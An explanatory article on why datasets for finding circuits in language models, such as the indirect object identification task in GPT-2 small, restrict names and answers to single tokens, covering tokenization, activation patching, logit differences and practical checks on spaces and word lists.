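# Single-token names and answers in the datasets used to find circuits in language models

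## Tokens, templates and circuits

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are units of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts. Researchers in this field often run a model on sentences they generate from templates, which have slots for names, places and objects. In many datasets built this way, each word that fills a slot is a single token. This rule, the single-token filter, makes the experiments much easier to run but limits the names and facts they cover.

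The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the parts of GPT-2 small that complete such sentences. This model is the smallest of four that OpenAI described in 2019. It appeals to experimenters largely because it is tiny by present standards, so they can test its parts one at a time.

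### How text becomes tokens

A model's finite vocabulary cannot contain every word people write. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) deals with this by building the vocabulary from frequent strings. It began as a compression technique, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each round adds one entry, so the designer controls the size of the vocabulary by choosing the number of rounds.

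Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first few merges produce "lo", then "low", and also "er" at the end of a word. These merges can also spell "lower", which is not on the list, with two symbols, "low" and "er". On real text, the same process turns common words into single symbols and leaves rare ones in pieces. Names are often among the rare ones. Of the 100 rare words they examined from their German training text, 21 were names.

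GPT-2 uses a variant of byte-pair encoding that starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues noticed that plain frequency counting wasted entries on strings such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation. They made an exception for spaces, because letting a space join a word compressed text much better and broke up few additional words.

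Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and software, distributes tokenizer code for GPT-2 that shows how the exception works. Before any merging, a pattern cuts the text into chunks, keeping each run of letters with the space before it. Merging then happens only inside chunks. The chunk " Mary" in the middle of a sentence and the chunk "Mary" at the very start of a text are therefore different strings of bytes, with different vocabulary entries. In the documentation's example, "Hello" at the start of a text becomes token 15496 and " Hello" becomes 18435, while " world" is 995 after either one.

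The model receives only these numbers. Nothing in the numbers 15496 and 18435 shows that they stand for the same word, so the model has to learn the connection in training. A word can also take a different number of tokens with and without the leading space. In the blog post *bpe blues*, nostalgebraist shows that " farther" is one token, while "farther" is three ("f", "art", "her") and " Farther" is also three. Whether a name is one token can therefore depend on whether a space is included. Templates nearly always put names after a space, so the leading-space token is usually the form that matters, and a misplaced space can spoil a dataset.

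### From tokens to a prediction

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next token. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

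The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that exposes a model's internal values, runs GPT-2 small on a sentence in which John gives a bottle of milk to someone. " Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, while " John" gets 15.35 and 4.5%. The logit difference is 2.74, so " Mary" is about 15 times likelier (e to the power 2.74). Other good continuations, such as " the" and " them", take up some of the remaining probability. The logit difference ignores them, which suits an experimenter who only wants to know how the model chooses between the two names.

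GPT-2 small has 12 layers between the input and the logits. Each token position carries a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which begins as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. A layer contains 12 attention heads and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and the earlier ones, and the match determines how strongly it attends to each. It then adds a transformed copy of the information at the attended positions (the value) to the current position. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits.

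In IOI, the name "Mary" appears near the start of the sentence, and the model makes its prediction at the end. Only attention heads can move information between these positions, so the task depends on them.

### The task and how well GPT-2 small does it

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. One is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", with [A] as the correct next word. Two are about a long argument and have no place or object. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. All of these names and words are one token long. Each template also has a version that swaps the first two names, so the answer is sometimes the first name in the sentence and sometimes the second.

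The person who receives something is the indirect object, IO for short. The person who gives is the subject, S, whose name occurs twice; S1 is the first occurrence and S2 the second. GPT-2 splits the Mary and John sentence into 14 tokens:

| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | " Mary" | IO |
| 4 | " John" | S1 |
| 5 | " went" | S1+1, the token after S1 |
| 10 | " John" | S2 |
| 14 | " to" | END, where the model predicts the answer |

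Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between IO and S, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It scored IO above S in 99.3% of them. The mean probability of the IO token was lower, at 49%, because it also takes into account all the other words that could follow. The 99.3% therefore measures only the choice between the two names, not how often the model would write the right word. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), took GPT-2 small's most likely token as its answer and measured an accuracy of 92% on its own version of the task.

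### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Activation patching can test whether a particular attention head helps the model choose Mary over John. The experimenter changes the prompt so that Mary does the giving and the correct answer becomes "John", runs the model on this second prompt, and saves the head's output at the last position. The experimenter then runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the head's output at the last position with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference between " Mary" and " John" drops, the head was carrying information that differs between the two prompts.

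The two sentences have the same grammar and both call for a name at the end, so patching will not reveal a head that deals with grammar or with the fact that a name is due. The main advice Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give in *How to use and interpret activation patching* is that a patching result is about the difference between two prompts, which the experimenter chooses. They also warn that the direction of patching matters. Putting a value from the altered sentence into the original run tests whether the head is necessary, and putting a value from the original sentence into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads can each do the job alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, while restoring either one to a broken run repairs it.

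*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues built their reference set from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that, for example, Alice and Bob went to the store and Charlie gave someone a drink. The average keeps what these prompts share, such as the fact that a head is outputting some name, but loses what varies, such as which name it is. It also loses the fact that a name has occurred twice, since no name repeats in the reference set. They averaged separately for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. They also tried setting outputs to zero, but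 the results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. To test a proposed circuit for the Mary and John sentence, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether " Mary" still scores higher than " John". The test is severe because it often ablates nearly the whole model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes that circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

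Faithfulness is the measure of how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues simply compared mean logit differences. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, and so kept 87% of it. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio with a baseline:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty model. Since papers use both definitions, two faithfulness figures for the same circuit may not be comparable.

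### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues describe the task as a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They found their circuit by working backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had already identified. The circuit is easier to follow in the order the model computes it.

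The first step happens at S2, the second " John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to S1 and signal that this token has occurred before. Induction heads signal the same thing less directly. Previous token heads have already copied information about the first " John" onto the next token, " went", and the induction heads at S2 attend to " went". In ordinary text, an induction head helps continue a repeated phrase by raising the score of the token that followed the word last time. In IOI, its output serves as a pointer to the name's first position. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the model builds that pointer.

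Four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), then bring the result to the end of the sentence. They are active at END, attend mostly to S2, and change the queries of the heads that will pick the answer, so that these attend less to John. The signal has two parts, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences and found that position had the larger effect. Reversing only the position information changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that John had the higher logit on average. Reversing only the name information reduced the difference to 1.77.

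Finally, the three name mover heads attend from END to the earlier names and copy the names they attend to into the output. Because John is suppressed, they attend mostly to Mary. Their average attention to the IO token was 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

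Unlike name mover heads, negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name mover heads mostly start copying only when the regular name movers are missing. Knocking out all three name movers together reduced the model's logit difference by just 5%.

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors, and it did. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model scored John above Mary in 23% of cases, up from under 1%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. But the circuit failed their hardest test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared how the two behaved. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, most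 of the original logit difference. The explanation covers the main route through the model but is incomplete on what the model does when parts of that route are removed.

The circuit remains a common point of comparison four years later. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tests a new circuit-finding method on IOI in GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines the published head classes in GPT-2 small and finds that the smallest set of heads meeting its criterion for sufficiency consists of three of the four S-inhibition heads. It repeats the analysis on five retrained copies that differ only in their random seed.

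In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a faithfulness of 0.956 for the 26 heads under mean ablation, using a ratio with an empty baseline. But the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the cases in which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. Such cases are rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so they barely affect an average over all prompts.

These later datasets keep the original restriction on words. Zhang and colleagues fill their templates only with single-token entries. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 new prompts and made sure that every name is one token for every model they tested.

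## Why the experiments needed one token per name and answer

Wang and colleagues explain in one sentence of an appendix that they chose one-token words so that their sequences would line up when they averaged the model's activations. This reason applies to every slot in the templates, including the places and objects, which are never the answer. Their experiments also relied on one-token names when they subtracted the scores of two names at a single position, and when they compared the outputs of attention heads with a single vector for each name. Both steps concern the answer, and names of several tokens would be a problem for both even if every prompt lined up. Code that processes many prompts at once often also requires all the prompts to end at the same position.

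A researcher who wants to include longer names may have to deal with only one or two of these conditions, depending on the experiment.

### Averages need matching positions

The TransformerLens tutorial uses eight IOI prompts of 15 tokens each, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The software puts a start-of-text marker at position 0, so the names are at positions 2, 4 and 10, and the model predicts the answer at position 14. The words vary between prompts (position 8 is " shops" in some and " park" in others), but every prompt has its repeated name at position 10 and " to" at position 14. This match of roles across prompts is called position alignment.

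Now replace " Mary" with a name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens. The tutorial uses each sentence twice, once with each person as the giver, so the change affects two prompts:

| Position | Original, John gives | Two-token name, John gives | Two-token name, John receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | " John" | " John" | " John" |
| 4 | " Mary" | name, part 1 | name, part 1 |
| 5 | " went" | name, part 2 | name, part 2 |
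| 10 | " John" | "," | "," |
| 11 | " gave" | " John" | name, part 1 |
| 12 | " the" | " gave" | name, part 2 |
| 14 | " to" | " bag" | " the" |
| 15 | (none) | " to" | " bag" |
| 16 | (none) | (none) | " to" |

Tokens before position 4 stay in place. Tokens after the new name move by one position, and if the name occurs a second time, the tokens after that move by two. The two altered prompts now have different lengths, 16 and 17 tokens. This is a problem for the tutorial's patching experiment, which copies values between these two prompts position by position. At position 12, it would put a value computed for " gave" where the value for the second half of a name should be.

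Suppose these two prompts replace the original pair among the eight. An average at position 10 then combines activations from six repeated names and two commas. The comma comes before the repeated name, and GPT-2's attention heads can only look backwards, so the activation at the comma can't contain information about whether a name will repeat. An experimenter who used this average for mean ablation would insert a value that matches neither the role of a repeated name nor that of a comma.

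Patching results have a similar problem. The tutorial averages the effect at each position over all eight prompts and labels the plot with the words of the first one, so effects at different words would be mixed under the label " John". If patching the repeated name fully restored the right answer in six prompts, and patching the comma did nothing in the other two, the plot would show an effect of about 0.75 instead of 1. In IOI, the positions that shift are also the most important, because most of the circuit's computation happens at the repeated name and the final " to".

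Token positions only have to line up among prompts that are averaged together. Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each template, so their templates could differ in length. Each mean replaces an activation at the same position in an IOI prompt, so the three unrelated names in their reference prompts must have the same number of tokens as the names they replace. Words in the other slots, such as the place and the object, must match in length too. In the tutorial's sentence, a two-token place would shift both the second " John" and the final " to", while a two-token object would shift only the final " to".

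A longer name can also change what the model computes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the position signal in their circuit mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. In the tutorial's sentence, the longer name falls between the two Johns and increases that distance from 8 tokens to 9. If the sentence began "When Mary and John", the longer name would come before both Johns and would not affect the distance. Relabeling every position does not remove this difference from the data.

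### The logit difference compares two scores at one position

The average logit difference over the tutorial's eight prompts is 3.552, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The difference ranges from 1.72 (odds of under 6 to 1) when the right name is " Dan" and the wrong one is " Sid", to 5.77 (about 320 to 1) when the right name is " Amy" and the wrong one is " Martin". Part of this variation comes from fixed preferences between names. For example, a constant in the model's last normalisation step raises the logit of " John" by about 1 relative to " Mary". Including each sentence twice, with each name as the giver once, cancels these preferences in the average.

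The calculation relies on both logits coming from the same position. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on the logits of all 50,257 tokens. At any one position this term is the same for " Mary" and " John", so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one log-probability from the other.

A two-token name, with tokens a and b, has no logit of its own. The model scores a after " to", and scores b one position later, once a is in the text. Comparing the whole name with " John" gives

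log P(a, b) − log P(John) = [logit(a) − logit(John)] + log P(b given a)

The part in brackets is an ordinary logit difference. The last term comes from the next position, where its normalising term doesn't cancel, so it depends on every other token that could follow a. It is also never positive, which puts the longer name at a disadvantage. An experimenter can drop the last term and score only a, but this only measures whether the model starts the name, and other names may start with the same token. Metrics for longer answers exist, but they aren't a simple difference between two logits.

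The one-token requirement itself applies only to the answer. In IOI, it also applies to the names in the prompt because the answer is always one of them.

### One output vector per name

Direct logit attribution shows which parts of a model push it towards an answer. GPT-2's output matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream, after a normalisation step. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of the model's parts, so the logit is a sum of contributions from those parts. To find a head's share of the logit difference between " Mary" and " John", the experimenter can subtract the vector for " John" from the vector for " Mary" and take the dot product of the result with the head's output.

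In the tutorial, the same calculation on the complete residual stream gives 3.552 again, which confirms that the method works. Two heads in layer 9 make most of the positive contribution, and one in layer 10 makes the wrong name about seven times more likely. Wang and colleagues used such projections to show that the more a name mover head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's vector, with a correlation above 0.81.

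The output matrix has no vector for a two-token name. The experimenter could use the first token's vector, but would then learn which heads promote that token rather than the whole name.

Wang and colleagues' copy score needs a single token at both ends. They computed it for each head as follows:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to that position.
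3. Apply the final normalisation and the output matrix to get a score for every token.
4. Check whether the original name is among the five top-scoring tokens.

The copy score, the proportion of 1,000 samples that pass, was the evidence that name mover heads copy names in general. With the sign of the matrix reversed, the negative name mover heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

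With a two-token name, it is unclear which position to start from in step 1 and which token to look for in step 4. One reason to start from the name's last position is that the model has read the whole name there. But to write the name after " to", the model must produce its first token first. A head that copies the token it attends to would score well on this test and still put the wrong half of the name first.

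### Reading the last position of a batch

Programs usually run many prompts together and store them in a rectangular array, one row per prompt. The tutorial's code takes the answer scores from the last column. If the prompts differ in length and the software pads the shorter rows on the right, the last column contains padding for those prompts instead of the prediction after " to".

The tutorial warns about prompts of different lengths and suggests adding filler words to the start of the shorter ones, looking up where each prompt ends, or having the library add padding on the left. With left padding, the library corrects the position numbers and stops the model from attending to the padding. The tutorial still keeps its prompts the same length because it later averages its plots over them.

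Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned. Adding one filler word to the start of the original Mary prompt makes it as long as the version in which John gives the bag to someone with a two-token name. The two prompts then match from " went" onwards, but the first " John" is at position 3 in the prompt with the filler word and position 2 in the other. Left padding has the same effect on the columns of the array, so it fixes the problem of reading the answer but leaves the earlier names misaligned.

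### The filter as an experimental control

The best argument for the filter is that it excludes a computation the experimenter is not studying. According to the TransformerLens tutorial, models often use many parameters in their early layers to convert tokens into a more useful form. Patching measures whatever differs between two prompts. If one name has one token and the other has two, the result will include how the model combines the longer name's tokens as well as how it chooses between the people. The tutorial strongly recommends avoiding tokenization issues wherever possible in exploratory work and returning to them when making the analysis rigorous.

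*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) makes the same argument about arithmetic. It uses problems such as "10 + 50 =" and allows only single-token numbers in both the question and the answer, so that the circuit for addition does not also include whatever the model does to write a number in several steps. This seems a good reason, because a model that writes 60 as "6" and then "0" makes two predictions and may not make both in the same way.

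The single-token requirement limited the arithmetic experiments to one of the three models studied, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tokenizers of the other two, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, split most numbers of two or three digits. Arithmetic accounted for 5 of the 136 comparisons that tested whether circuits transfer between versions of a task, all of them in Llama. Qwen's measured accuracy on sums of two numbers was 28.6%, against 97.2% for Llama. But Qwen's target answer was a fragment of a number, so this is weak evidence about how well Qwen adds.

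For names, the main drawback is that the circuit cannot include any part of the model that GPT-2 uses only for longer names. A circuit found on filtered names is evidence of how GPT-2 chooses between two one-token names. Researchers would have to test separately whether it handles other names the same way.

The filter matches words by their number of tokens, but that does not make them interchangeable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with eight possible objects, including "a drink", "the bag" and "the keys". They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. When they regenerated the dataset with other random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. The object is never the answer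 in this task, and each of the eight is an article and a short common noun. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for each object, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest.

### Convenience in recent work

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they chose IOI partly because a single-token answer makes success easy to score. They did not need alignment, since their prompts were roughly 15 to 25 tokens long and they averaged the model's internal features over the last three tokens of each.

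*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also allows entity names of any length in the prompt, because it treats each entity as a range of tokens when patching, but it still considers only single-word predictions.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks attention heads without comparing positions. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and looks for directions that paraphrases of the same prompt share. This gradient has one entry per weight regardless of prompt length, so the paraphrases don't have to align token by token. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but further down the ranking, the method was worse than patching-based ones at finding the induction and duplicate token heads. The paper still scores most tasks by comparing two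 tokens. In the tasks about countries, it scores only the first token of answers that take several, such as "Turkmenistan".

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, instead made their prompts uniform. They studied how models write out chains of logical steps, and used single letters from A to Z as the premises. Their program accepts a pair of prompts only if both have the same structure, and may generate up to ten times as many pairs as it needs. The correct token and its competitor then fall at the same position in both outputs. They acknowledge that the letters leave out the variety of real premises, but they also tested the heads they found on two existing logic benchmarks. Disabling these heads lowered the accuracy of one model, phi-4, to 35% and 41%, close to chance.

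### What is essential and what is habit

To average or copy values at particular positions, researchers need to know which positions correspond across prompts. They can do this even when names span several tokens or prompts differ in length. Wang and colleagues showed this when they patched the outputs of their S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer openings. They kept the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name constant, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

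*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses the same idea on a larger scale. The experiment adds a learned prefix to a logic problem, which changes the model's verdict on whether an argument is valid. A prefix of m tokens moves every token of the problem m places along. Because this offset is known, the patching code can match token i of the plain prompt with token i + m of the prefixed one, even though the prompts differ in length. In 24 cases with the model Gemma, copying all the prompt tokens at one layer undid 79% of the change, while copying only the last token before the answer undid about 1%.

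Names can have several tokens as long as the names in each comparison have the same number. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how models interpret drug names, and compares each real name with three altered versions. Its patching data include only the 168 sets in which all four names match in length and all four full prompts do too. Matching both matters because a long name in a short sentence could otherwise give the right total. Rai and colleagues give a simpler example, a version of IOI with the labels "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. The prompt ends with "Person", so the model only has to supply the letter, and GPT-2 small gets 99.8% of these right. Names of unequal length need a more general method, such as a schema that assigns spans of tokens to roles.

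Patching does not require a one-token answer either. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies it to models that read values from bar charts, and scores each number by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, with the correct earlier tokens in place. The logit difference does have to compare two tokens at the same position, but Nguyen and colleagues measured it in the middle of a long output. Taking the scores from the last column of a batch is only a coding convention, and the experimenter can instead look up the right position for each prompt.

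Direct logit attribution and the copy score are harder to adapt to multi-token names, because both work with the vectors of individual tokens. A researcher who only wants to patch IOI prompts could use two-token names, provided that the two names in each prompt begin with different tokens. But they would have to define a new score to repeat Wang and colleagues' test for name mover heads on those names.

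## Building a single-token dataset: spaces, word lists and checks

To build an IOI dataset, the experimenter picks a model, writes templates, and fills them from lists of names, places and objects. Most mistakes at this stage involve spaces. These mistakes are easy to miss because the code still runs and produces a logit difference.

### Choose the model first

The word lists depend on the model, because each tokenizer has its own vocabulary. For example, "Nancy" is a single token for BERT, but GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy" (An and Rudinger, 2023, *Nichelle and Nancy*). An and Rudinger sorted 686 first names by their token count in BERT to study whether that count affects a model's answers. The effects were weaker in GPT-2, and they suggest the difference in tokenizers as one possible reason.

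Token numbers also differ between models. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (Cook, 2025) reports that " world" is token 995 in GPT-2 but 1917 in ChatGPT's tokenizer, so it is safer to store the word lists as text and convert them again for each model.

Tokenizers also differ in how they treat the start of a text. GPT-2's tokenizer adds nothing by default, but Hugging Face's version has an option, add_prefix_space, that puts a space in front so that the first word gets the same token as it would mid-sentence. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 2 adds this space automatically. *I blame the tokenizer* (Quarel, 2024) describes a problem this caused with translation prompts that all started the same way. To save computation, Quarel wanted to run the shared beginning once and then only the endings, which meant tokenizing the endings separately. The tokenizer then put a space before each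 ending that wasn't in the full prompt.

The extra space sometimes stays separate and sometimes merges with the next word, so deleting the first token would not have fixed this. For example, "hello" at the start of a text becomes the single token " hello". Quarel worked around this by putting a globe emoji in front of every ending. The emoji is a token in Llama 2's vocabulary and isn't part of any longer token, so the space before it stays separate. The code then removes the first two tokens, the space and the emoji. Llama 3's tokenizer doesn't add the space, so code that is correct for Llama 2 can be wrong for Llama 3.

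### Put a space before every slot

All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates open with an ordinary word such as "Then", "When", "After" or "Friends", and every slot comes after a space. A template that opened with a name would cause problems, as in "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". GPT-2 has different tokens for the opening "Mary" and the " Mary" after the comma, so no name token occurs twice, and the circuit starts by detecting a repeated token. If John is the giver instead, " John" does repeat, but the correct answer is " Mary" and the prompt contains only "Mary". A head that copies the token it attends to would therefore produce the wrong one.

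In both cases the experiment also tests whether the model connects the two forms of the name. The easiest fix is to start the template with another word. The start-of-text marker that TransformerLens puts at position 0 doesn't help, because it doesn't add a space before the name.

An opening bracket or quotation mark directly before a slot causes the same problem in the middle of a sentence. Quarel's translation prompts put each word in quotation marks with a space after the opening mark (Français: " jour") so that the word keeps its usual form.

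The space before a name can be part of the template or part of the name. In the TransformerLens tutorial, it is part of the name. The template is "When John and Mary went to the shops,{} gave the bag to", with no space between the comma and the slot, and the list contains " Mary" and " John", so the same string can fill the slot and serve as the answer. Wang and colleagues' templates have a space before each slot, so they need names without one. Mixing the two formats causes errors. The tutorial's template with bare names gives "shops,Mary", and Wang and colleagues' templates with the tutorial's names give two spaces in a row. Printing a few prompts as lists of tokens will show either mistake.

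### End the prompt before the space

The published IOI templates are complete sentences that include the answer, such as "[B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Muhia's (2022) public version of the dataset, *ioi*, has the same form. The experimenter has to cut off the last name to get a prompt. If the code does this by replacing the name with an empty string, the space before it remains and the prompt ends in "to ". As Cook notes, a trailing space becomes its own token.

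The prompt can end with or without a space, and the experimenter can score the answer with or without one:

| End of prompt | Answer scored | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| "a drink to" | " Mary" | "to Mary", split as usual |
| "a drink to" | "Mary" | "toMary" |
| "a drink to " | " Mary" | "to  Mary", with two spaces |
| "a drink to " | "Mary" | "to Mary", split in an unusual way |

Only the combination in the top row is right for GPT-2. The bottom row also produces the right text, but GPT-2's tokenizer always keeps a single space with the letters after it, so this split would not have appeared in the model's training data.

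The logit difference is a poor test for these mistakes. A model that would never write "toMary" still gives scores to "Mary" and "John", and the difference between them may even have the right sign. Checking which tokens the model ranks highest is a better test. TransformerLens has a function that prints the prompt and answer as tokens, the rank of the answer, and the ten most likely next tokens. On the tutorial's example, " Mary" comes first. If the experimenter had entered the answer as "Mary", without the space, " Mary" would still come first and "Mary" would rank somewhere below it.

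### How much a single space can matter

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the effect of this choice on multiple-choice tests. These prompts usually end with "Answer:", and the evaluator takes the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Some published evaluations put the space after the colon in the prompt and score "A", "B", "C" and "D", while others end the prompt at the colon and score " A", " B", " C" and " D". In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423.

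There is an argument for scoring either "D" or " D". The option list in the prompt puts each letter at the start of a line, without a space, so "D" is the same token that labels the option. But the tokenizer attaches the space to the letter in "Answer: D", so " D" is the token that would normally appear there.

The study tested 15 models with both versions on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, and on five other datasets. Attaching the space to the letter raised MMLU accuracy in all 15 models, and the gain was statistically significant in 13. The table shows five of the 15 models. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

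| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17% | 60.28% | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |

The best model on MMLU is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with one convention and Qwen 2.5 72B with the other. Calibration improved in 12 of the 15 models, by a factor of about four in Gemma 3 4B.

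The headline figure of 11% comes from one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, which went from 63.3% to 75.0% on one of the smaller datasets. The paper's text reports this gain for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but its full results list the two numbers under TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. No model gained more than 2.5 points on MMLU.

The effect persisted when the study changed the option list. Shuffling the answer options five times changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about one point, less than the space did. Putting a space before each letter in the option list, so that the labels matched the answer tokens, reduced the gain from 2.5 points to 1.4. But when the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain fell to half a point and was no longer significant.

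An experimenter could easily overlook a difference of one or two points. Someone looking for a multiple-choice circuit could end every prompt with a space, see reasonable accuracy, and never learn that the model was working with an unusual token split. The study didn't cover the models' internals, so it doesn't show whether the circuit would change too.

It also found an exception to the rule about final spaces. With the options numbered 1 to 4, both versions gave identical results, because Llama 3.1 splits " 1" into a space and "1". A prompt for a numerical answer in this model should therefore end with the space, so that the digit is the next token. To check which rule applies, the experimenter can tokenize the complete sentence, including the answer, and cut it just before the answer's token.

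### Test each word in the form the template uses

An and Rudinger give the split for "Nancy" without a leading space, so someone who tests a list of bare names in GPT-2 would discard it. An IOI template contains " Nancy", which is a different string and has to be checked separately. The two forms of a word can have different token counts. Cohen, in *LLM breakdown 1/6*, shows that " banana" is one token in GPT-2 while "banana" is more than one. A count of single-token names therefore means little unless we know whether the names were tested with a leading space.

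Tokenizers can also distort the count by adding to the text automatically. Llama 2's tokenizer puts a start marker in front of every text, so even the word "a" becomes two tokens, with IDs 1 and 263. A filter that keeps only single tokens would then reject every word. Quarel turns the marker off with a setting (add_special_tokens=False). Llama 2's tokenizer also adds a space at the start of the text, which is harder to spot. If the experimenter passes it " Mary", the text it splits begins with two spaces, and a name that is a single token may fail the test.

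Mueller and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their MIB benchmark by testing each name inside a short sentence, "I am {name}". The name follows a space there, as it does in the templates, and anything the tokenizer adds at the start of the text comes before "I". A simple way to run such a test is to tokenize "I am" and "I am Mary" and check that the longer text has exactly one more token.

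Their names had to pass this test in four models with different tokenizers (GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B). This left 166 first names, more than the 100 that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 alone. Some of the words came from Wang and colleagues' lists, and ChatGPT suggested others, which the team checked by hand. They divided the names into four separate groups, one for each part of the benchmark, so that a private test set could show whether a circuit also works for single-token names that weren't used to find it.

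A person should read the final list, because a token count doesn't show whether a word fits the sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studies gender bias with sentences that mention two people by profession and then use a pronoun for one of them. In one example, a doctor gives away apples to a nurse because "she" has too many. The paper's list of single-token professions includes both "counselor" and "counselors", and the plural doesn't work with "she". Articles can cause errors too. Wang and colleagues' templates have "a" before the object, so "apple" would give "gave a apple". This prompt has the right number of tokens, so an automatic count wouldn't catch the mistake. The person reading the list should also check whose names are missing, since short token counts are more common among white and male names in the United States.

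### Check the lengths and balance the names

After choosing the words, the experimenter should tokenize every prompt and compare the lengths within each template. The TransformerLens tutorial prints all eight of its prompts as tokens, which is practical for a small set. For thousands of prompts, code can check that each template gives a single length and that the repeated name is always at the same position. The position check matters because prompts of equal length can still be misaligned.

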